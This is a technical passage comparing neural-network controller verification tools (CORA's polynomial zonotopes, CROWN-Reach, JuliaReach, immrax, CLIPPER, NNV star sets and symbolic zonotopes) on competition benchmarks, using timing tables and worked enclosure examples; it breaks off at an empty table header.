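CORA took 411.6 s to verify the standard controller and had to split the starting set recursively to do it. It verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 s, about 180 times faster. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), CORA makes set-based training efficient by passing zonotopes through the network in batches on a GPU.

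The training helps the proof in two ways. A narrower output set makes the set of states after the next cycle narrower. Smaller sets also narrow the error bands at the neurons and mean that fewer ReLU neurons need an approximation.

The benefit extends beyond polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and its time fell from 134.9 s to 22.5 s. JuliaReach and immrax have a listed proof only for the robust controller. The comparison covers only one controller of each kind, so the factor of 180 may not carry over to other tasks. Sasaki and colleagues also do not report how the training affects driving performance, such as how quickly or smoothly the robot reaches its goal. Set-based training is not itself a proof, so reachability analysis is still necessary.

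### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds and many pieces

CROWN-Reach is CORA's closest rival in this competition. It uses a method from α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for networks without a plant, to enclose each output of the controller between two linear functions of the state:

w₁ · x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ w₂ · x + b₂ for every x in the current set.

It then combines these bounds with Taylor models of the plant, computed with Flow*. Because the bounds are functions of the state, they preserve the linear part of the control input's dependence on the state. The gap between the two linear bounds covers any curvature in the network's response.

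The small ReLU network used earlier, with output max(0, x) − x for x between −1 and 1, shows the difference. Its output lies between the lines −0.5x and 0.5 − 0.5x, which are 0.5 apart. The polynomial zonotope approximates the output with a quadratic polynomial, so its error band is only half as wide. But splitting the input at zero makes the linear bounds exact on both halves, which is why splitting suits CROWN-Reach well.

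CROWN-Reach's main disadvantage is that it needs many pieces when many coordinates are uncertain. On the quadrotor, it split three position coordinates into eight parts each and one velocity into two, which gave 1,024 pieces and took almost 58 minutes. CORA took 33 s, about a hundredth of the time. This agrees with Ladner and Althoff's earlier quadrotor test, in which straight lines alone were not enough. But the curved network enclosure may not account for the whole difference, because the two tools also analyse the plant differently.

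Hardware could explain part of the gap. CROWN-Reach can run its network analysis on a GPU, and the published description of the competition server does not list one. But a GPU would not speed up the Taylor models, which run on ordinary processors.

Both tools reached a definite answer on the full starting set in 12 of the instances in the table. CORA was faster on five of them and CROWN-Reach on seven, mostly by a few seconds. CROWN-Reach was three times as fast on the standard navigation controller, where CORA also had to split. With VerticalCAS included, the tools verified 14 instances each. All 14 of CROWN-Reach's proofs cover the full starting set, compared with 13 of CORA's, because CORA has no full-set proof for the less robust double pendulum.

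### immrax: fast proofs of a different property

immrax encloses the whole loop in a larger system of differential equations, whose variables describe the bounds of the reachable set. A single trajectory of this larger system then gives an enclosure for every moment. The method is very fast. immrax verified the cruise controller in 0.12 s, compared with 3.2 s for CORA, and two TORA controllers in about 0.04 s each.

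These times are for a different problem, because immrax supports only continuous feedback. A proof for continuous feedback does not cover a digital controller like TORA's, which holds each command for 0.5 s. On the single pendulum, the two kinds of feedback lead to opposite answers.

immrax's result on attitude control is unclear. In the 2026 report, immrax's results table lists the benchmark as falsified, but the text says that the team verified it. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) names attitude control as one of two problems on which immrax's result differed from the others, which supports the table. But a falsification requires a run that enters the unsafe box, and the 2026 report describes none. The benchmark description also says that the aim is to show that the specification does *not* hold, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove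 that it does.

### A newer rival, in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues introduced CLIPPER in September 2026. It encloses both the plant's equations and the network between linear functions, passes these bounds through many control cycles at once, and splits the sets where this promises the greatest improvement. Their experiments replace each plant's differential equation with a single forward Euler step per control cycle:

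next state = state + δ · (rate of change at the start of the cycle),

where δ is the length of the cycle. All the tools in their comparison analyse this simplified plant.

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances and CORA solved eight. The other four tools each solved fewer. CORA had the tightest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. The table compares some of these results with CORA's competition results. Since the computers differ, only the last two columns are directly comparable.

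| Instance | CORA, competition | CORA, Euler version | CLIPPER, Euler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 60.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 13.3 s | 79.1 s |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | Inconclusive | 3.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 s | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard | 411.6 s | 265.1 s | 865.1 s |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 s | 7.4 s | 105.5 s |

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation controllers. In these problems the vehicle turns, which rotates the set of states. CLIPPER stores that set as an axis-aligned box, and Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect explains its slower results.

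CORA also failed on the airplane and docking problems in this comparison. Akinwande and colleagues attribute its failures on attitude control and the airplane to a set representation that scales poorly with the number of state variables and network size. But CORA verified attitude control and the 12-dimensional quadrotor in the competition, so size alone cannot explain these failures. The Euler version changes the plant's motion, and the settings came from CORA's scripts for the continuous-time problems. For cruise control, the team had to lower the order limit because CORA crashed at the original value.

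TORA shows how much the Euler version can change a problem. Without its rotating weight, the real cart would oscillate with a constant amplitude. With an Euler step of 0.5 s, the amplitude grows by about 12% per step and triples in ten steps. The two specifications that require TORA to reach a box hold in continuous time but appear to fail in the Euler version.

There is also a problem with the third TORA instance, in which the cart has to stay between −2 and 2. If the Euler step is 1 s, as the paper states, three steps take the cart's position from x₁ to

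2x₂ − 2x₁ + 0.2 sin x₃ + 0.1 sin x₃′,

where x₂ is the starting velocity, x₃ the starting angle of the weight and x₃′ its angle one step later. Since x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ at most −0.6, the new position is below −2.3 whatever the controller does. Every run therefore breaks the specification, yet the paper lists proofs by five tools, including CORA and CLIPPER. Either the programs analysed a different step or plant from the one described, or the proofs are wrong.

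CLIPPER can refine either its enclosure of the plant or individual neurons, and on these benchmarks it always refined the plant enclosure. On the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons had an input range that contained zero during the first pass. For small controllers like these, improving the enclosure of the plant may matter more than improving the enclosure of the network. However, CLIPPER's linear bounds are less accurate for a curved plant than CORA's quadratic approximation, so the balance may be different in CORA.

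### Earlier comparisons with POLAR, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*

When Kochdumper and colleagues introduced their method for network controllers, its main rivals were Verisig 2.0, POLAR and ReachNN*. Verisig 2.0 passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. POLAR does the same but can replace activation functions with Bernstein polynomials, which are built from values of the function at evenly spaced points. ReachNN* fits such polynomials to the whole network at once. The table shows the times that Kochdumper and colleagues published for five problems with two or three state variables. Each cell lists the time for a sigmoid controller, then for a tanh controller.

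| Problem | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN* | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 49 s / 48 s | 69 s / failed | 23 s / 25 s | 2 s / 8 s |
| B2 | 8 s / failed | 32 s / failed | 10 s / 3 s | 1 s / failed |
| B3 | 47 s / 43 s | 130 s / 128 s | 37 s / 38 s | 3 s / 3 s |
| B4 | 12 s / 11 s | 20 s / 20 s | 4 s / 4 s | 1 s / 1 s |
| B5 | 1,063 s / 168 s | 31 s / failed | 25 s / 31 s | 2 s / 2 s |

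Polynomial zonotopes were the fastest method in every case except B2 with the tanh controller, which only POLAR could verify. CORA also crashed when Wang and colleagues ran it on a problem also called B2. Their starting box has four times the area of those for B1 and B3, which makes the problem harder. But CORA verified the sigmoid controller from the same box, so the tanh network must also contribute to the failure. Neither paper explains the failure.

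The large differences in speed are less reliable than they look. Kochdumper and colleagues measured only their own method and took the rivals' times from earlier papers, which used other computers, because each tool's developers had tuned the settings themselves. Wang and colleagues later ran the tools on one computer. POLAR-Express, their new version of POLAR, is identical to the old one for sigmoid and tanh networks when it uses a single processor thread. On B1 with the sigmoid controller, it took 1.1 s, instead of the 23 s in the table, while CORA took 6.7 s. For a cruise controller with tanh neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues list 312 s for POLAR and 2 s for their own method, while Wang and colleagues measured 4.5 s and 3.7 s. The differences between the two sets of times are too large to ignore, even though some of the problems differ slightly and Wang and colleagues tuned the settings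 to get enclosures of similar size.

On larger problems, with 12 threads for POLAR-Express, their results were as follows:

| Problem | CORA | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, tanh | 3.7 s | 2.8 s | 1,980 s |
| Docking, smaller starting set | 33.5 s | 45.5 s | Unknown |
| Attitude control | 1.9 s | 8.6 s | Unknown |
| Quadrotor | Unknown, 2,219 s | 529 s | Unknown |

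More seriously, Wang and colleagues also report that CORA's sets for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not valid enclosures. On B5, both CORA's sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools, so the discrepancy may come from a mistake in how the problem was set up. The quadrotor result looks more like an error in the set computation, but the paper does not trace the cause. That result is a reason to check CORA's enclosures against independent simulations, even though the version tested was several years older than the one in the 2026 competition.

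Improvements to POLAR have also reduced two advantages of polynomial zonotopes. POLAR-Express stores the errors from each layer with the matrices that later layers apply to them, much as a polynomial zonotope does with its independent generators, and encloses them in an upright box only at the end of the network. This reduces the wrapping effect within the network. Its formula for ReLU neurons is also tighter in some cases. On the input range [−1, 9], its quadratic polynomial has an error band of width 0.81, compared with 1.87 for the closed formula of Kochdumper and colleagues. The two polynomials are identical when the input range [l, u] satisfies |l| ≥ u.

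As described in the earlier section on the plant, the dependent factors in CORA's polynomial zonotopes record how the states depend on the starting state, until order reduction removes those factors. Wang and colleagues leave this out when they classify CORA as a tool that encloses only the range of the states.

### Why the airplane passed in one paper and fails in the competition

Kochdumper and colleagues list the airplane among the problems their method verified, with a time of 7 s, but CORA falsified the airplane benchmark in 2026. These are probably different problems.

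The airplane benchmark and its comparison times came from earlier experiments with JuliaReach. Sherlock, one of the tools tested, required a ReLU function at the network's output, so the researchers changed the controller. The modified controller did not satisfy the original specification and let trajectories spread quickly, so they chose a smaller starting set and compared only reachable sets and running times. JuliaReach's 29 s in the table is therefore the time to compute a reachable set, not to prove a specification. The same is probably true of the 7 s for polynomial zonotopes, although Kochdumper and colleagues do not state which starting set they used.

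The competition uses the original controller and the full starting set, in which three velocities and three angles each range from 0 to 1. The airplane must keep its sideways position between −1 and 1 for 2 s. If all six values start at 1, the equations of motion give an initial sideways speed of 1.27. At that speed the airplane would cross the limit after 0.79 s. The controller doesn't correct its course in time, and JuliaReach finds a violation from this starting point within 0.7 s.

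## When do polynomial zonotopes beat ordinary zonotopes?

Ordinary zonotopes take little computation. Linear maps are exact for both ordinary and polynomial zonotopes, but exact bounds are quick to compute for an ordinary zonotope and NP-hard to compute for a polynomial one.

Ordinary zonotopes also stay small. If a program approximates each activation function with a line, each layer adds at most one generator per neuron. A set that starts with ten generators therefore has at most 160 after three layers of 50 neurons. With quadratic polynomials and dependent errors, the limit was about 3.75 million.

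### When the curvature is too small to matter

When a set becomes ten times narrower, its linear terms shrink by a factor of ten and its quadratic terms by a factor of a hundred. The earlier loop, in which the controller cancels the plant's quadratic term, shows the effect. With a starting radius of 1, the ordinary zonotope has a radius above 300 after five cycles, although the true set does not grow. With a starting radius of 0.1, the zonotope's radius is still below 0.2 after ten cycles but exceeds 200 after 25. With a starting radius of 0.01, it grows only to 0.013 in 50 cycles. For a small starting set or a short horizon, ordinary zonotopes are good enough in this loop.

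The controller may also be almost linear over the set. A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever none of its neurons switches on or off, and very few neurons could switch in CLIPPER's first pass on the unicycle. A smooth network can be almost linear too. When Xie and Alanwar perturbed a network's input slightly, two polynomial approximations agreed to eight digits because each neuron was practically linear over its input range.

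A much tighter curved set may not help us prove more. Xie and Alanwar tested softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. In one test, a linear approximation gave an output set with 6.3 times the true area, and polynomials of degree 8 reduced this to 1.3 times. They also measured how uncertain the scores could be while they could still prove which class wins. The true limit was 0.750. The better of their two linear approximations reached 0.614, the corresponding polynomial of degree 8 reached 0.613, and the best result, at degree 2, was 0.654.

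### How JuliaReach combines zonotopes and Taylor models

JuliaReach is the competition tool that relies most on ordinary zonotopes. It uses them for the network and Taylor models for the plant, following the method of Schilling and colleagues. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The program encloses the Taylor model of the current state in a zonotope.
2. It passes the zonotope through the network, using a linear approximation for each neuron.
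3. It converts the resulting set of control inputs to a Taylor model.
4. It joins this Taylor model to that of the state and computes the plant's motion for one cycle.

Schilling and colleagues limit the losses in these conversions in two ways. First, they use structured zonotopes, made of n arbitrary generators and an upright box, where n is the dimension. In step 1, the linear terms of the Taylor model become the n generators, and the box covers the higher powers and the error interval. In step 3, the generators become linear terms again and the box becomes the error interval, so this conversion is exact. The network's output usually has too many generators for this form, so the program first encloses the surplus generators in a box.

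Second, step 4 uses the original Taylor model of the state for the plant, and the zonotope from step 1 serves only as the input to the network. For example, the first coordinate of the curved set from the first section is 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a². Rebuilding it from the zonotope would give 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b with an error of ±0.3, and the a² term would be lost for the rest of the computation.

Trapiello and colleagues point out that the method preserves linear dependencies in the conversions but still loses the dependence of the network's output (the control input) on its input (the state).

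An implementation of step 4 should also give the new inputs their own variables. Schilling and colleagues justify the merger by saying that the state does not depend on the inputs. That is true of the new inputs, but after the first cycle the state depends on the previous inputs. Reusing the previous inputs' variables could falsely link the state to the new inputs and make the set too small.

In a linear loop, losing the link multiplies the width of the set by the same factor whether the set is large or small. Without the link, the toy loop's radius grew from 1 to 58 in ten cycles, so a radius of 0.01 would grow to 0.58. Splitting the starting set gives each piece more room to grow before the proof fails, but each piece still grows by the same factor.

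### JuliaReach and CORA in the 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report the results below, all from the same server. The table omits VerticalCAS, docking, CartPole and the instances that both tools falsified. A tool can falsify a controller by following a single bad starting state, so falsification times are weak evidence of how it handles large sets.

| Instance | JuliaReach | Boxes used by JuliaReach | CORA |
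|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified, 0.5 s | 1 | Verified, 3.2 s |
| TORA, reach a box (tanh) | Verified, 0.1 s | 1 | Verified, 2.4 s |
| TORA, reach a box (sigmoid) | Verified, 0.1 s | 1 | Verified, 4.7 s |
| TORA, stay in a box (ReLU) | Verified, 65.6 s | 240 | Verified, 9.0 s |
| Unicycle | Verified, 7.1 s | 21 | Verified, 8.0 s |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 s | 12 | Verified, 4.1 s |
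| Attitude control | Verified, 7.2 s | 1 | Verified, 5.2 s |
| Navigation, robust | Verified, 7.6 s | 1 | Verified, 2.3 s |
| Navigation, standard | No proof | | Verified, 411.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | Verified, 824.7 s | 72 | Unknown |
| Quadrotor | Unknown, 9.5 s | | Verified, 33.4 s |

JuliaReach does best where curvature is small. In the cruise control problem, the only nonlinear term in the plant is air drag, 0.0001 times the squared speed. Each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s, so the curvature is tiny, even though the initial distance between the cars varies by 21 m.

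The three TORA problems show the effect of the starting box's size. For the two smooth controllers, the box is between 0.02 and 0.03 wide in each coordinate and the horizon is ten cycles. For the ReLU controller, the box is 0.1 wide in every coordinate and the horizon is 20 cycles. JuliaReach's team split this larger box into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 pieces with sides between 0.02 and 0.033, almost the size of the smooth controllers' box. Each piece took about 0.27 s. CORA's team reports no splitting for this problem.

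Splitting quickly becomes impractical as the number of uncertain coordinates grows. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach can prove the specification if each of the six uncertain coordinates starts between −0.004 and 0.004 instead of −0.4 and 0.4. Covering the original box would take 100⁶ (a trillion) boxes of that size. At 10 s each, that is more than 300,000 years on one processor. The team doesn't say that 0.004 is the largest radius that works, but even boxes ten times as wide would take almost four months.

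The less robust double pendulum is the only problem in the table that JuliaReach proves and CORA doesn't. JuliaReach split the starting set into 72 boxes, which took about 11 s each. If CORA's team had done the same and each box had taken as long as their inconclusive run, the total would have been about seven minutes, roughly half of JuliaReach's time. Nobody has reported such a run, so it is unclear whether CORA could prove the specification this way.

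### How much of the difference comes from the set

Some of the difference in speed comes from software. JuliaReach is written in Julia, a compiled language, and CORA in MATLAB. Between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, JuliaReach's developers reworked their Taylor-model libraries, and JuliaReach's time for TORA with the ReLU controller fell from 232 s to 66 s on the same hardware. Its time for the less robust double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, and for the unicycle from 16 s to 7 s. CORA's times hardly changed. CORA's advantage on the ReLU problem therefore shrank from about 26-fold to sevenfold, with no reported change in the kind of set either tool uses.

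The two tools also analyse the plant differently. In every run whose settings they list, JuliaReach's team kept only linear terms in the state variables, but kept terms up to order 3 or 5 in time. The Taylor models in these runs are therefore flat sets with an axis-aligned box for the error, much like structured zonotopes. The conversion in step 1 then loses nothing, because the plant analysis has already put the curvature into the error box. The competition thus compares flat and curved sets better than the name "Taylor model" suggests. JuliaReach might do better on the quadrotor with quadratic terms, though the computations would take longer.

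Tuning matters too. The error tolerance for JuliaReach's plant analysis ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. On the unicycle, JuliaReach's analysis assumes the disturbance is constant but unknown, whereas CORA's lets it change at any moment. JuliaReach's proof therefore covers fewer disturbances, although the two run times look comparable.

### Tests that change only the set

Kochdumper and Althoff compared three kinds of set in the same program, on plants without neural networks. Their quadratic zonotopes are the dense form from 2013, limited to a total degree of 2. For the Van der Pol oscillator, they used the same time step, order limit and other settings for all three.

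| Plant | Ordinary zonotopes | Quadratic zonotopes | Sparse polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, 2 variables | No proof, 9.3 s | No proof, 13.4 s | Proof, 16.5 s |
| Drivetrain, 11 variables | Proof with splitting, 221 s | Proof with splitting, 93 s | Proof without splitting, 15 s |

The aim was to show that the oscillator's limit cycle is stable, using a starting set 0.34 wide in one coordinate and 0.12 in the other. Without splitting, only sparse polynomial zonotopes kept the set small enough to show this. The paper gives the set sizes only in plots, so we don't know by what factor they differed. In a separate run with a time step of 0.0001 s, the sparse polynomial zonotope closely followed the bent shape of the exact reachable set after 3.15 s.

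The drivetrain switches between several linear models, and its engine torque has to be at least 59 Nm after 1.5 s. The program handles the switches by rescaling time, which introduces nonlinearity. Without that nonlinearity, curved sets would have no advantage. Kochdumper and Althoff also used a starting set half as wide as the benchmark's.

On the oscillator, a run with sparse polynomial zonotopes took 1.8 times as long as one with ordinary zonotopes. If that ratio holds, ordinary zonotopes are faster only when they need no splitting, because even one split requires two full runs, which take longer than one run with polynomial zonotopes. The drivetrain times are consistent with this. In a closed loop the ratio can be much higher, because quadratic polynomials also increase the number of generators inside the network.

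Two other examples in the paper give no clear comparison. On a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables, polynomial zonotopes took 10.1 s and an earlier CORA run with ordinary zonotopes took 11.8 s, but the two runs used different computers. A model of a gene network with 48 state variables took 122 s with polynomial zonotopes, which shows that they can handle many variables. However, Kochdumper and Althoff did not run the other sets on this model.

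### Symbolic zonotopes keep the linear link

A program can preserve the link between state and control input without curved sets. Trapiello and colleagues use symbolic zonotopes, which are ordinary zonotopes with an identifier for each factor. Their program encloses the network and the plant in linear functions of these factors and introduces a new factor for each approximation error. When it adds two sets, it sums their generators for each factor they share, as exact addition does for polynomial zonotopes.

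In one of their examples, the next state is sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where x starts between 0 and 1 and the disturbance w lies between −1 and 1. With x = 0.5 + 0.5a₁, the program obtains

sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42a₁ + 0.03a₃
u = 0.1 + 0.2a₁ − 0.1a₂,

where a₂ and a₃ represent approximation errors. Writing a₄ for the disturbance, the next state is

0.35 + 0.22a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 0.03a₃ + 0.1a₄,

which lies between −0.1 and 0.8. If the program treated sin(x) and u as unrelated, the range would be [−0.5, 1.2].

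Identifiers also help when the plant analysis takes several steps per control cycle. Suppose a step turns x into −x + u, with x and u both between −1 and 1. After two steps with the same u, the state is back at x, and the program finds the correct range of [−1, 1]. Without identifiers it would get [−3, 3].

Quadratic terms from the network and the plant can't cancel each other, as with any ordinary zonotope. The program limits each set to 200 factors and merges the least important ones to keep the representation small.

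Trapiello and colleagues tested the method on problems from the 2021 competition, using an ordinary laptop. They approximated each plant with Euler steps, usually much shorter than the control cycle, but did not bound the approximation error, so the proofs apply only to the approximated plants.

| Problem | Euler step | Number of steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.001 s | 20,000 | 1.5 s |
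| Unicycle | 0.001 s | 10,000 | 21.4 s |
| Cruise control | 0.001 s | 5,000 | 0.4 s |

All three proofs succeeded without splitting. The TORA result is the most informative, because JuliaReach's team split the same starting set into 240 boxes. TORA's plant has only one nonlinear term, 0.1 times the sine of an angle, so the linear link between state and input probably matters far more than curvature in this case. With an Euler step of 1 s, the program instead proved that TORA leaves its permitted box at the third step, which agrees with the calculation in the previous section.

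For the quadrotor, by contrast, the curvature of the network does seem to matter. Ladner and Althoff's run with straight lines also kept the linear link, but it failed where quadratic polynomials succeeded.

Symbolic zonotopes also failed on one version of the double pendulum, with all four variables starting between 1 and 1.3. Trapiello and colleagues then split the starting set automatically. Because the factors of the starting set keep their identifiers, the program can calculate how much each contributes to the set that violates the specification. It halves the range of the most influential factor and repeats the analysis. It completed the proof in 5.1 s, after 19 splits had divided the starting set into 20 pieces. This version uses a single Euler step of 0.05 s per control cycle, so its time isn't comparable with JuliaReach's 825 s.

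### Polynotopes add the curvature back

Trapiello and colleagues extend symbolic zonotopes to polynotopes by allowing powers and products of the factors. They approximate ReLU neurons whose input range is roughly balanced around zero by a quadratic polynomial with a narrow error band. On [−1, 1] the band is 0.125 wide, half as wide as with the closed formula of Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues. But the coefficient of x² is 0.5 instead of 0.25, so for an input that fills the interval, adding up absolute values gives bounds of [−0.5, 1.125], slightly wider than the [−0.5, 1] of a straight line.

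The paper tests polynotopes only on networks without a plant. For networks with two inputs and one to four hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, computing the sets took 0.2 to 3.3 s, and plots show that the sets follow the curved outputs closely. The paper doesn't report the sets' areas or compare polynotopes with symbolic zonotopes on the same networks, so it doesn't show how much a closed-loop proof would gain from the added curvature.

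## When do polynomial zonotopes beat star sets?

A star set is convex, like an ordinary zonotope, but it can also store linear inequalities between its factors. This suits ReLU networks, whose outputs are made of flat pieces. On a single ReLU neuron, star sets are about as accurate as polynomial zonotopes. Any advantage of polynomial zonotopes must therefore come from their curvature or from tracking more accurately how the control input depends on the state.

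### Exact analysis

A ReLU neuron is linear as long as its input x stays on one side of zero. If x can be positive or negative, exact analysis splits the star set in two. One part gets the extra inequality x ≥ 0 and passes through unchanged. The other gets x ≤ 0, and its coordinate for this neuron becomes zero. Both parts are star sets, and together they contain exactly the true outputs.

For example, the small network used earlier outputs y = max(0, x) − x, with x between −1 and 1. The copy with x ≥ 0 gives y = 0, and the copy with x ≤ 0 gives y = −x. Their union is [0, 1], the true range.

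Splitting at every neuron can produce up to 2ᵛ sets for v neurons, but the number is much lower if the network has few inputs. The single pendulum's controller has two inputs and 25 neurons in its first hidden layer. Each of these neurons switches on or off along a line in the input plane, and 25 lines divide a plane into at most 326 regions, far fewer than 2²⁵ (about 34 million).

In a closed loop, the sets multiply again in every cycle. If each set splits into only three per cycle, there are 3.5 billion sets after the pendulum's 20 cycles. A program therefore has to merge them, which makes the result inexact. For one ReLU neuron with inputs between −1 and 1, the possible pairs of input and output form two line segments, which have no area. The smallest convex set containing both is a triangle with an area of 0.5.

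Exact analysis also requires piecewise linear activation functions, so it cannot be used on the sigmoid and tanh controllers in the quadrotor, attitude control and docking benchmarks.

### The triangle relaxation

The approximate method uses this triangle from the start and never splits. For a neuron with input bounds l < 0 < u, the program adds one new factor for the output y and three inequalities:

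y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities bound the output from below by the two branches of ReLU, and the third bounds it from above by the line joining the ends of ReLU's graph. The resulting triangle has area |l|u/2, which is always half the area of the band that ordinary zonotopes use. The table compares the triangle's area with the areas of the bands for the two quadratic approximations described earlier.

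| Input interval | Triangle | Quadratic, closed form | Quadratic regression | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| [−1, 3] | 1.50 | 2.08 | 1.66 | 3.00 |
| [−1, 9] | 4.50 | 18.7 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| [−9, 1] | 4.50 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

On a balanced interval, the triangle and the closed-form band have the same area. The closed-form band is smaller, by at most 7%, when u is between 1 and about 1.8 times |l|, and larger otherwise. Regression gives a smaller area than the triangle on the balanced interval but a larger one on the other three. Polynomial zonotopes therefore have no general advantage on a single neuron.

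The excess is also in different places. The triangle is exact at both ends of the input interval and loosest at zero, where it allows outputs up to 0.5 on [−1, 1]. The quadratic band has the same width everywhere. For the small network, the triangle gives

0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x,

so the bounds on y are [0, 1], which is exact. The polynomial zonotope's range is [−0.25, 1], and the quick bounding method widens it to [−0.5, 1].

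Star sets give exact bounds for the stored set because the verifier computes them by linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but finding exact bounds for polynomial zonotopes is NP-hard.

The disadvantage of star sets is the number of linear programs they require. Tight bounds on one neuron take two, so a network with 300 hidden neurons, like TORA's ReLU controller, can need 600 per pass and 12,000 over 20 cycles. The programs also get larger during the analysis, because every relaxed neuron adds a factor and three inequalities.

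### What convexity costs

Suppose a car starts at the origin and drives 10 m in a straight line, but its heading θ is uncertain by 0.5 radians in either direction. Its possible final positions form an arc of radius 10 m centered on the origin. Star sets are convex, so any star set that contains the arc also contains the chord between its ends, however many inequalities it has. The middle of that chord is only 8.78 m from the origin, and the proof fails if there is an obstacle there.

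With θ = 0.5a, a polynomial zonotope can store the arc as

(10 − 1.25a², 5a − 0.21a³)

with an error of about 0.03 m. Splitting helps the star set too. If the program cuts the range of θ into four pieces, the gap between arc and chord shrinks from 1.22 m to 0.08 m. As before, this is practical with one uncertain coordinate but not with six.

Linear inequalities can sometimes do the work of curvature, however. In the earlier loop where the controller cancels the plant's quadratic term, the next state is x + 0.5x² + u with u = −0.5x². Ordinary zonotopes grew from a radius of 1 to more than 300 in five cycles. A star set can enclose each square in a new factor q that satisfies

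q ≥ 0, q ≥ 2x − 1, q ≥ −2x − 1, q ≤ 1.

The next state is then x + 0.5q₁ − 0.5q₂, where q₁ comes from the plant and q₂ from the network. For x between 0.5 and 1, the difference q₁ − q₂ is at most 2 − 2x, so the next state is at most x + (1 − x) = 1. For smaller x, the difference is at most 1, so the next state is again at most 1. The lower bound follows by symmetry. The radius therefore stays at 1 in every cycle, as it does with polynomial zonotopes.

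A star set can thus prevent the explosion in this loop only if the program uses star sets for the plant as well as the network.

### How NNV runs a closed loop

NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University, is the main verification tool based on star sets. Tran and colleagues introduced it in 2020. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA's reachability analysis, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe in their 2025 competition report. One control cycle has four steps:

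1. NNV passes the star set of states through the network and obtains one or more star sets of control inputs.
2. If there are several, it merges them into one.
3. It encloses the states and control inputs in zonotopes, and CORA computes the plant's motion for one cycle.
4. NNV turns the resulting zonotope back into a star set.

Step 4 is exact, since a zonotope is a star set whose only inequalities are −1 ≤ ζ ≤ 1 for each factor. Step 3 loses accuracy because a zonotope can't store any other inequalities. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so one that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area. For a single neuron, the conversion therefore loses all the accuracy that the triangle gained over the straight-line band. In a deeper network, some of the gain remains because the triangles also tighten the bounds on later neurons.

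The conversion can also break the link between state and control input. In the small network, the pairs (x, y) form a triangle with an area of 0.5. Enclosing the states and control inputs separately gives the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1], with an area of 2. Schilling and colleagues criticise this conversion loss.

None of this is necessary when the plant is linear and in discrete time. The next state is then a linear function of the current state and the input, and the image of a star set under a linear function is exactly another star set. The state and the input can therefore share their factors and inequalities for the whole run.

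### CORA against NNV, 2022 to 2025

CORA and NNV both took part in four editions of the competition. In the first, each team used its own computer (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). Since the following year, all tools have run on the same server (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, 2023). Both tools are written in MATLAB, so the programming language does not explain the differences in speed.

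The table shows the 2025 results for everything except VerticalCAS. The third column gives how many pieces NNV split the starting set into, where its team reports this.

| Instance | NNV | Pieces | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified, 26.8 s | | Verified, 3.1 s |
| TORA, stay in a box (ReLU) | Verified, 25.0 s | | Verified, 9.7 s |
| TORA, reach a box (tanh) | Verified, 63.5 s | 768 | Verified, 3.2 s |
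| TORA, reach a box (sigmoid) | Verified, 118.3 s | 384 | Verified, 6.0 s |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 99.5 s | 1,400 | Verified, 3.8 s |
| Navigation, robust | Verified, 405.3 s | Split, number not given | Verified, 2.0 s |
| Airplane | Falsified, 36.0 s | | Falsified, 2.7 s |
| Unicycle | Unknown | | Verified, 8.1 s |
| Attitude control | Unknown | | Verified, 3.4 s |
| Quadrotor | Unknown | | Verified, 30.4 s |
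| Navigation, standard | Unknown | | Verified, 423.5 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | Unknown | | Falsified, 5.2 s |
| CartPole | Unknown | | Verified for a smaller starting set, 241.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | Unknown | | Unknown |
| Docking | Unknown | | Unknown |

Both tools reached the same verdicts on the eight VerticalCAS instances. In total, NNV verified nine instances, falsified six and left eight unknown. CORA verified 14, falsified seven and left two unknown, and it solved every instance that NNV solved.

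In 2024, CORA verified 13 instances, falsified seven and left three unknown, while NNV had the same totals as in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). CORA's additional proof in 2025 was for the standard navigation controller, which it verified by recursively splitting the starting set. CORA verified the unicycle, attitude control and the quadrotor in each of the four years, and NNV never verified any of them.

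The falsified instances are again weaker evidence about the sets, since one starting state that leads to a violation is enough to falsify an instance. NNV showed the airplane's violation by starting from a smaller region. The more robust double pendulum controller fails at one corner of the starting set, and NNV's "unknown" result for it may only reflect how its team searched for violations.

The speed gap between NNV and CORA has narrowed on two of TORA's controllers, but not on its ReLU controller or on cruise control. The next table lists NNV's time and then CORA's for these four problems, whose specifications did not change.

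| Instance | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
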